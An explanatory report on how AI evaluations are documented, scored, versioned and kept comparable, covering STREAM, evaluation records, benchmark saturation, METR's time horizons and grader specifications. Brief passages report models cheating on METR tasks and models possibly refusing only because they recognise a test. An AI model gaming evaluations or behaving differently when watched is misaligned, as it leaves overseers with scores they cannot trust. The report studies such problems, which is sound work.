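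Under the criteria on threat relevance, a report must name the ability tested, the kind of attacker and the route to a weapon. It must also give the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and state whether the tester chose those scores in advance. It must include a sample question with an answer, which none of the three reports did. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested knowledge of facts or the ability to plan. The difference matters because a model that can plan an attack is much more worrying than one that can only recite facts about a pathogen.

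Nine criteria cover how the tester built and graded the test, including the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed. A report must also disclose changes to the benchmark designer's recommended method, because the method can affect whether a model's improvement is visible. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for the single best answer, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asked for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader of the report alone would have missed this improvement, though OpenAI can hardly be blamed, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder version when OpenAI wrote the report.

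A report must state which model versions were tested, which safeguards were active, and how the testers elicited the model's abilities. Full credit for elicitation requires details such as how the testers developed their prompts and how much computing they allowed for each answer, and none of the three reports earned it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, since attackers may find a way round them. The version without safeguards can score lower, as it did on two chemical or biological tests in one OpenAI report, perhaps because the training that removed refusals had also damaged the model's abilities.

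The criteria on performance ask for suitable summary scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be most useful, because one very dangerous answer may matter more than a harmless average. For the uncertainty criterion, a report on model A could read in three ways:

An evaluation report must give each result with its confidence interval, the number of runs and the number of requests. "Model A gave 6% unsafe answers" does not meet this requirement, and "Model A gave 6% unsafe answers (95% confidence interval 3.9–8.1%)" meets only part of it. "Model A gave 6% unsafe answers in a single run of 500 requests (95% confidence interval 3.9–8.1%)" meets it in full.

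Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's did not.

Google did worse at comparing its model with people. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for the virology test, but Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's six results, Gemini was ahead on three and possibly level on the other three. This is much more informative than a comparison with earlier models. However, the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours Gemini. STREAM requires developers to report such differences, along with who the experts were, how much time they had and what they could look up.

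The last five criteria cover interpretation and can apply once to a whole report. The report should include what the developer concluded about risk, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, a forecast for the near future, and any important disagreements. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion. Developers usually weigh several kinds of evidence, but they can still publish a rule. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, such as beating human experts on two or more benchmarks.

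Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied by some test in some report, and eight were fully satisfied. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human or automatic grading, which probably explains the lower total of 23. Individual reports did much worse. OpenAI's at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying one another. These were among the most detailed reports available, so three chosen at random would probably have scored lower.

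### Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever

Scoring a report against STREAM takes several people and some debate, which is too slow for thousands of results. Every Eval Ever is a common data format and a public repository for test results. Each record holds the score and, where available, the individual answers. It also has fields for settings such as the temperature, maximum answer length and prompt, and for whether the developer, an outsider or both together ran the test. Converters translate the output of widely used testing software into this format.

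*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with data on the models and with benchmark descriptions that a language model extracts from papers and code repositories. An Evaluation Card traces each score to its source. For example, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of a set called MATH-500, as published by the firm Artificial Analysis. The similarly named *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate format for short evaluation summaries.

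Each card shows whether the settings needed to repeat the run are present, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it can be compared with other scores. A summary view puts this in plain language for officials, and a research view lists the missing fields. The cards don't give grades, so developers have no safety grade to advertise.

The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the limits on the run were always missing. In the 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none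 of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures describe a collection of records, so they probably overstate how much testers left out. If a developer reported a temperature in a PDF but nobody entered it in the repository, it would presumably count as missing. The same caution applies to the finding that the median benchmark had documentation for only three of the 28 required fields (10.7%). Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the system, and many fields for the rest may have been empty because the software had no description to read.

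Another finding, which should be more robust, is that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences are due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. If two testers each drew their own 100 questions for a model that answers half of such questions correctly on average, their scores would differ by more than five points nearly half the time. Results that came only from the developer were rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%) and more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%).

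### The audit of twelve benchmark papers

Tests of agents need longer reports than question-and-answer tests, because the result also depends on the tools, the stopping rule and the computer environment. After their experience with SWE-bench Verified, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks with fixed questions. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of these fields:

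| Field | What full disclosure includes | Average, 8 agent papers | Average, 4 older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Software version, tools, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, number of attempts, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens processed, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
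| Failures | Number of failures of each kind, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, even though two methods can reach the same accuracy when one uses a thousand times as much computing. None of the papers identified its test environment by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents. Several gave only a tag, a name that the owner can later attach to different contents, so someone who follows the same instructions a year later may get a different environment.

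The agent papers' lower average comes from the fields for identity, cost and failures. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which applies only to agents, pulls the average down. But in their table, the agent papers did better on that field than they did overall, and without it their average would fall to 0.36.

The scores depend heavily on one auditor's judgement. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both described their sampling method and used one attempt per task, which is enough for full marks on model settings under the written scoring rules, but AgentBench got 1 and SWE-bench got 0.5. The auditor's stated reason for the lower score was that the SWE-bench paper didn't name the software that ran its open model, but the AgentBench paper didn't either. MBPP, an older benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing used in training, while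 SWE-bench got nothing for a similar figure.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their work a pilot and say that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. They audited too few papers for the averages to represent the whole field. Perhaps most usefully, they found omissions but no false statements. If authors just forget to write things down, the best remedy is harness software that records the details automatically.

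### Do reporting standards change behaviour?

Supporters of reporting standards often point to medicine. McCaslin and colleagues say that CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials, helped its field, but they don't say how much. The effect is hard to measure by comparing medical journals, because those that adopt a checklist early may already have stricter editors. Even if CONSORT did make reports more complete, the trials themselves may not have improved, and AI companies may not respond as medical researchers do.

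Machine learning has had some success with checklists. The NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and other conferences now have similar requirements. A conference can reject a paper, but a developer publishes its own model report without an editor's approval. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

There are also many reporting formats to choose from. Reuel and colleagues compare their cards with 15 earlier formats and tools, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes another checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test a named model on a practical task. VERSIO-AI is designed as a small addition to existing checklists, which should limit the extra work. Still, with so many standards available, a developer may pick one that its report already satisfies.

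McCaslin and colleagues tried to make STREAM hard to satisfy with empty phrases. They asked for specific facts, such as the question writers' experience and whether someone else had checked the answer key, and avoided vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed. They also wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences often sufficed.

Someone could test whether developers will write those sentences by scoring newer reports the way Reed and colleagues scored the spring 2025 reports, then comparing the results. Higher scores would not prove that STREAM caused the improvement, since Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. A conference could get stronger evidence by giving a checklist to a random half of its authors and having reviewers score all the papers without knowing who had received it.

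### Reporting on a secret test

Some of the information an outside reader needs to assess an evaluation would be dangerous to publish, including questions about weapons with good answers and detailed accounts of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their methods private.

Redaction solves part of the problem. McCaslin and colleagues show a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the names of the pathogen and the modification blacked out. Readers can still see that the question is of about average difficulty and that a good answer needs genetic targets, laboratory steps, safety measures and a way to check the result, so they can tell whether the test measures practical planning or is only a quiz.

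For details that can't be published even in this form, STREAM accepts an attestation. The developer shows the material to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the public report includes that party's statement. The strength of the attestation depends on what the statement covers. A statement that the party received the prompts is much weaker than one that it repeated 50 of the tests and got similar results.

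Outside checks of this kind seem to be rare in published research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten AI alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a sample of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, but outside checks are clearly not routine.

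Navaie also proposes a four-level disclosure ladder to reconcile openness with safety and commercial confidentiality. A simpler arrangement might be enough for the buyer's test. The public would get the definition of an unsafe answer, a few redacted samples and a table with 500 rows. Each row would give a request's number, subject and severity, and whether each model's answer was unsafe, but not the text. Approved researchers could read the less dangerous requests and answers, and a government institute could read all of them.

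An outsider could use the public table to recalculate the confidence intervals, compare the two models request by request, or give weapons requests ten times the weight of fraud requests. If the table also listed repeated attempts, the outsider could count a request as unsafe when any attempt failed. The outsider could not apply a wider definition of harm, because that requires reading the answers again. The table also would not show whether the requests were realistic or the grader competent, so the attestation should cover those points.

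### A complete report on a bad test

If a developer sent model A 500 requests for help with shoplifting and published every detail, including the requests, all the answers, the settings, the grader's errors and the funding source, an outsider could repeat the run exactly and recompute the score under any scoring rule. The result would still provide almost no evidence about how the model handles requests for help with weapons.

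McCaslin and colleagues accept this limit and warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a report can satisfy it even if the tests or conclusions are badly flawed. A low STREAM score is also weak evidence that a test was bad, since careful researchers sometimes fail to write down what they did. In the shoplifting case, full disclosure would at least let readers quickly see that the test had nothing to do with weapons, which they could not tell from a report that gave only "500 hazardous requests" and a score of 6%.

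## Which parts of an evaluation last

Even a complete report on model A loses most of its readers once the developer replaces the model, which may happen within months. The tester doesn't have to start again from nothing, though, because the parts of an evaluation go out of date at different speeds:

| Part | In the example | What ends its use |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 6% unsafe answers for model A | The developer changes or withdraws model A |
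| Rank | B first, A second | Another company releases a better model, or the test can no longer separate the best ones |
| Test items | The 500 requests | The requests leak into training data, nearly every model passes, or someone finds errors in the grading |
| Protocol | The way the tester chooses and sends requests and grades the answers | The threat changes, models start to behave differently in tests, or someone finds a mistake in the method |
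| Archived report | The answers, grades and settings | Missing details; a new model doesn't make the old record wrong |

A protocol includes its items, but this section treats them separately because a tester can replace all 500 requests and keep the rest of the procedure.

### How test items wear out

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 text benchmarks, defines a benchmark as saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models, even if their scores are well short of perfect. If A and B were the two best models, the buyer's test would already be saturated, since it can't tell them apart. The buyer could still use it to check the 7% limit or to catch a bad update.

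Saturation is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities. A low score on a hard test of weapons knowledge is some evidence that a model lacks that knowledge. Once every new model scores near the top, testers can't use the test to rule out dangerous knowledge in any of them.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, lasted about 14 months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems at the launch in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are for different sets of problems,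 but the corrections could not explain such a large rise.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, on 23 February 2026. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

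Such errors matter more as models improve. If a model fails 400 of the 500 problems, most of those 400 are too hard for it, and 82 bad tests make little difference. If it fails only 100, the bad tests may account for most of the failures.

A tester can fix a grading error by correcting the answer key and regrading the stored answers. But if a problem has leaked, the tester can only drop or replace it, because nobody can work out from the stored answers how the model would have done if it had never seen the problem.

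Items can also become outdated without any leak or error. If criminals stop asking chatbots for advice and have AI agents carry out the fraud instead, the 500 written requests will cover less of the danger. Yu and colleagues suggest letting outsiders submit new attacks, then checking them and adding them to numbered versions of the benchmark.

### METR's time horizon

METR's work on time horizons is a well-documented case of a method that lasted longer than its test items. Most benchmarks can't show progress over many years because each new one starts a new scale, as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so a ten-second task and a ten-hour task fit on the same scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks that test skills needed for research or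 software engineering.

METR lets a model attempt each task several times, records every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a task of about 70 minutes.

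On 29 January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper end of its confidence interval fell from 21 hours to 12. The horizons of other models changed much more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

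METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, so the switch probably didn't raise its horizon, and the new tasks account for most of the rise to 320. Some of each difference is random variation between runs.

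On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had inflated the best models' horizons. The curve-fitting had included a penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat (METR, 2026). For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. METR had kept the results of the attempts, so it could refit the curves without running any model again.

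A better analysis doesn't help when the tasks are too easy. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a tester needs tasks a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated". Since 8 May, METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

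On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the designs and considered none of them useful. METR still plots time horizons, but part of the protocol has changed along with the tasks, because a researcher's opinion is a different kind of score from an automatic pass or fail.

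### Rescoring old results

METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can also recalculate its results. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

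ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at the human times instead. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this with the available data and has asked METR for the data needed.

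A list of ranks would have been useless for this work. Opus 4.6 led with about 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models changed by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6 would probably still rank first, but its lead over GPT-5.2 would shrink from about 100% to perhaps 10–30%. Someone who had kept only the ranks would not notice any change. (METR suspects that a handful of AI research tasks, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good, explain the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.)

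### Converting results between versions

When a tester changes the items, old and new scores aren't comparable until someone works out how to convert one into the other. Testers usually do this by running the same models on both versions or by keeping some of the same items in both.

Suppose the buyer's tester writes 500 new, craftier requests and runs three models on both sets:

| Model | Unsafe answers, old requests | Unsafe answers, new requests | New odds ÷ old odds |
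|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 (6%) | 57 (11.4%) | 2.02 |
| B | 25 (5%) | 47 (9.4%) | 1.97 |
| C | 50 (10%) | 91 (18.2%) | 2.00 |

The odds of an unsafe answer are the number of unsafe answers divided by the number of safe ones, and for every model they roughly double from the old requests to the new ones. Model D, which its developer has retired, gave 40 unsafe answers and 460 safe ones to the old requests, an unsafe rate of 8%. Doubling its odds from 40/460 to 80/460 gives an estimated rate of 80/540, or 14.8%, on the new requests. The tester can use this estimate to compare D with a new model that was tested only on the new requests.

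The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 21% even if the errors for the three linking models are unrelated. If D had been run on the new test and scored 14.8%, the interval would have been about 12% to 18%.

Leaked requests can distort the conversion. Suppose the tester adds model E, which trained on the old requests and gave 10 unsafe answers to those but 85 to the new ones. E's odds of an unsafe answer rise tenfold, which raises the average increase from twofold to threefold. D's estimated rate then goes up from 15% to 21%, although D never trained on the leaked requests.

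The conversion also fails if the new version tests something else. In the earlier breakdown by subject, A did worse on fraud and B did worse on weapons. If the new test were equally difficult but had equal numbers of fraud and weapons requests, A's rate would fall from 6% to 4.5% and B's would rise from 5% to 6.9%. No single conversion can lower one model's rate and raise the other's, so the tester would have to convert each subject separately.

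Keeping common items works even if nobody can run the old models any more. If 100 of the old requests stay in the new test, the tester can compare a new model's answers to them with D's stored answers. The tester needs D's result on each request, not just its overall 8%. The old requests have also had the most time to leak.

METR's move to version 1.1 used elements of both methods. METR kept 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged and redid its estimates for 14 of 33 models. It left out the others because, for example, they were no longer available or had been far from the best when they came out. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, largely because the tasks had changed, so progress looked faster.

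For the long-run trend, METR had to combine new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the old and new estimates may not be comparable, because both versions of GPT-4 that METR re-estimated got much lower horizons on the new tasks. The older models' horizons might also have dropped if re-estimated, which would make the trend steeper.

Open-weight models would provide a better link between versions of a test because no developer can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A tester could run the same few models on every version. MLCommons already uses open-weight reference models to set its grades.

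### The case for protocols and reports

METR's experience supports a more general argument, that most of the lasting value of an evaluation is in its protocol and reports. It has four premises:

1. Developers replace models faster than buyers and governments change their questions.
2. A tester can use the same protocol on each new model, while a score applies to only one.
3. People find errors in tests after the results are out.
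4. With a full record, they can correct old results and compare them with new ones. With only a score or a rank, they usually can't.

The first premise is true of METR, which applied its method to about 20 models in the 14 months to May 2026. FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and METR's own correction support the third premise.

An evaluation's method lasts longer than its items, and the items may be the expensive part. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, which is understandable when each attempt takes a skilled person a day or more. If most of the budget goes into tasks that saturate within a year or two, most of what it paid for stops being useful in that time.

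The fourth premise depends on a full record, which is rare. Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all groups of results lacked a record of at least one setting. They also had to deal with the same model appearing under different names, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", and an old score is hard to use if nobody can tell which version produced it.

### Protocols that go out of date

Protocols may also become unreliable over time. If model A refuses hazardous requests only because it recognises the style of the buyer's test, repeating the protocol will reproduce the misleading result. Cheating causes a similar problem, as METR found when its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule.

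A protocol may also have been poor from the start, in which case it can mislead people for as long as it stays in use. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a very small and biased sample. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims that OpenAI's internal data from June to October show much slower growth on real research tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work and that the horizon does not measure how much of a job AI can do.

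This objection weakens the argument but does not defeat it. METR has changed its tasks, software and curve-fitting while keeping the same basic measure. It would be sensible to give every protocol a version number and a review date, and to retest a few models whenever the protocol changes. If a model gives unsafe answers much more often when a new method hides the test from it, the old results need a warning. Old logs may also help, because testers can search them for signs of cheating or test recognition that they have since learned to spot.

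### Who needs results for retired models

Few people will look up a model's results once it is no longer available. Those results are nearly worthless to a buyer choosing a product now, and a sensible tester wouldn't spend much on reconstructing them.

Researchers who study trends need results for older models. METR can't estimate how fast time horizons are growing without figures for GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, the model's stored answers are the only evidence left, whereas anyone can rerun an open-weight model. Testers with limited money should therefore take particular care over the records of important closed models. They can skip the many models that were never among the most capable, as METR did.

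### Standards that nobody uses

A standard's durability hardly matters if nobody adopts it. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a 2026 report for NIST, Julia Lane of New York University finds very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. One reason is that people often treat developing a standard as a goal in itself. Lane stresses that a standard has no value of its own and depends on adoption, which is hard to measure. Possible measures include downloads, citations, surveys of potential users, and published reports that follow the standard's rules.

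Lane proposes evaluating standards as economists evaluate social programmes, by estimating what would have happened without them. Suppose 20% of companies' test reports gave confidence intervals before a reporting standard came out, and the share then rose to 50% among companies that adopted the standard and 40% among similar companies that didn't. The standard would account for about 10 points of the adopters' 30-point rise. Even that could be an overestimate, because companies that adopt a voluntary standard may have been improving faster anyway.

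Nobody had applied this approach to standards when Lane wrote, so it is only a plan for testing whether standards work. One passage in the report claims that consensus standards developed with their users "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, which assumes what the proposed studies are supposed to test. The studies could also take a long time. Lane notes that investments in agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, and few AI protocols are likely to stay in use that long. Evaluators will probably have to rely on early signs, such as whether test reports become more complete.

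A protocol can still be useful without wide adoption. METR's method, which did not come from a standards committee, became valuable because one organisation kept applying it and published data that others could check. Before a committee spends years on a new measurement standard, it could ask whether any tester has committed to using it on each new generation of models.

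## Specifications and reference implementations

A tester who follows a written protocol still needs software to send the requests and grade the answers. Most testers use software that somebody else wrote, and it may not do exactly what the protocol requires. If the two differ, somebody has to decide which one defines the official score.

### Text, code and test cases

Standards committees divide their documents into normative and informative text. Normative text contains the requirements that anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet. Informative text, such as examples and background notes, explains those requirements without adding to them. ISO and IEC use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, while internet standards often use "MUST" for a requirement.

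The buyer's protocol could contain this requirement:

> The grader shall count a refusal in any language as safe.

An informative note might add that refusals are usually short. A grader that marked a long refusal as unsafe would still violate the requirement, even if its programmer had relied on the note.

A committee also has to choose which details to make binding. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026), a specification for the digital identities of AI agents, makes the rules for verification, authorisation and failures binding, and leaves storage, indexing and server layout to developers. This line is harder to draw in an evaluation standard, because the wording of a prompt looks like a technical detail but can change the score.

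A reference implementation is software published to show one working way of carrying out a specification. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2025) defines a reference solution as one that satisfies the benchmark's problem specification, and uses its results as a baseline for other solutions.

An independent implementation is a program that other people write from the specification without copying the reference code. A conformance suite is a set of test cases with known correct outputs. For a grader, it could be 200 stored answers that experts have labelled safe or unsafe, and the grader would conform if it gave the same labels.

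### One fault under four rules

Suppose the reference grader recognises refusals from a list of English phrases, such as "I can't help with that". A reviewer finds that 12 of the 30 answers it marked "unsafe" for model A are refusals in other languages. Even if everyone agrees with the reviewer, A's official rate depends on whether the written specification or the reference grader defines the standard.

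If the written specification takes precedence over the code, A gave 18 unsafe answers out of 500, or 3.6%, and the maintainer has to fix the grader. A programming mistake then can't change the meaning of "unsafe", and people who don't read code can still argue about the definition. However, the specification has to be precise. The requirement about languages settles this case, but it doesn't determine how to grade an answer that refuses in its first sentence and gives half the instructions in its second.

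If the code takes precedence over the document, the official unsafe rate remains 6%, because "unsafe" means whatever this version of the grader marks as unsafe. This penalises a model for refusing in the user's own language, which is hard to defend. The advantage is that two testers who run the same phrase-matching grader on the same answers will always get the same count, without having to interpret anything. The maintainer can then correct the document to match the code, or release a new grader that produces a new official rate.

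A standard can also make both the text and the code authoritative and say which takes precedence, as contracts in two languages often do. A natural order is to follow the text wherever it covers a question and the code wherever it doesn't. A's rate is then 3.6%, because the text includes refusals in any language. If the committee had left out the words "in any language", people could argue that the text didn't cover the point, and the rate might be 6%. If the code takes precedence instead, the rate is 6% with or without those words.

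If the conformance suite governs, the result depends on which cases it contains. Suppose one of the 200 stored answers is a refusal in French with the label "safe". The reference grader fails the suite, the maintainer repairs the grader, and A's rate falls to 3.6%. If all 200 answers are in English, the grader passes and A's rate stays at 6% until somebody adds such a case. The outcome is worst if the maintainer produced the "correct" labels by running the reference grader, because the suite would then contain the fault and a competitor's grader that handled French properly would fail.

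| What governs | Model A's official rate | What has to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | 3.6% | The grader | Somebody has to interpret vague wording |
| The code | 6% | The document, or the grader in a new version | A bug becomes the rule |
| The text first, then the code | 3.6% if the text covers languages, otherwise 6% | The grader, or nothing | People dispute whether the text is silent |
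| The conformance suite | 3.6% if a case covers the fault, otherwise 6% | The grader, or nothing until someone adds a case | Faults outside the test cases survive |

The choice affects both model A's rank and its certification. With 30 unsafe answers (6%), model A ranks behind model B and fails the strict certification rule. With 18 (3.6%), it passes because its upper bound falls to 5.0%, and it ranks ahead of model B, provided that B's 25 unsafe answers are all genuine.

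For safety evaluations, it is probably best to let the written specification govern, use the reference implementation to fill gaps, and use a conformance suite to find faults. The buyer wants to know how often a model helps with crimes, and a program's output is useful only as evidence of that.

### Correcting scores after publication

If the written specification takes precedence, the correction also applies to past results, so the tester has to regrade A's stored answers. Everyone else who used the faulty grader should regrade every model they tested, because correcting only the models whose developers complained would favour those developers. Testers who kept only total scores, not the answers, should mark the old scores as doubtful.

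If the code takes precedence over the specification, the old scores need no correction, but they apply only to the old version. The same 500 answers can officially score 6% under version 1.2 and 3.6% under version 1.3. Anyone comparing models across the two versions then has to convert the scores, even though the requests are the same.

Readers should be able to tell from the version number that such a change has been made. NAAIMES recommends semantic versioning, in which the first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Under that scheme, the repaired grader would go from 1.2.0 to 1.2.1, which looks trivial even though the repair cuts model A's rate by two-fifths. A better rule would be to raise at least the second number whenever a fix could change a published score.

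*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a protocol for testing AI systems on office work, forbids changing an answer key or scoring rule after seeing a vendor's response. Any material change to the answer key requires a new version number and a recorded review. All three authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to companies, although they tested none of its products.

Their rule led to a harsh result for one system, which combined two of the GLM models. The protocol required the final answer to be a bare object in the JSON data format, but in 23 cases the system returned a valid object wrapped in ordinary prose. Stenstrom and colleagues counted these as failures. They concede that a more tolerant program would have recovered most of the answers, but they had published the requirement before any run and declined to regrade after seeing the scores.

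That was the right decision, and it is consistent with correcting the twelve refusals, because the JSON grader followed a strict specification and the refusal grader violated the specification. Testers can fairly repair code after the results are in if the repair makes it meet a requirement they had already published. Changing the requirement itself at that stage is much more suspicious, because they already know who will benefit.

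Companies sometimes revise published figures without notice. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found changes to five figures. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The mathematics score listed for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some of these changes may have been honest corrections, but anyone who copied the 2% could not easily find out that OpenAI had withdrawn it. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested requiring companies to explain what changed when they revise a published figure.

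An erratum for model A needs only a few lines:

> We have corrected Model A's count of unsafe answers from 30 (6%) to 18 (3.6%). Grader 1.2.0 counted refusals in languages other than English as unsafe. Version 1.3.0 fixes this. We have regraded all models.

### Three MMLU scores for one model

Software can change a score a great deal even when nobody has made an obvious mistake. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports what the leaderboard's operator found when it ran three implementations of MMLU on the same models:

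| Model | Original code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original MMLU code, HELM and EleutherAI's harness used slightly different prompts. For example, EleutherAI's harness left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. The three implementations differed more in how they read a model's answer. The original code picks whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so a model can get a question right even if it would have written an unrelated word. HELM uses the text the model produces, so an unrelated word is wrong. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, with the letter and the text together.

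LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with EleutherAI's harness than with the original code, and fell behind Falcon-40B. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weak model that performed close to chance, scored seven points higher with the harness. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points therefore could not convert scores from one implementation to another.

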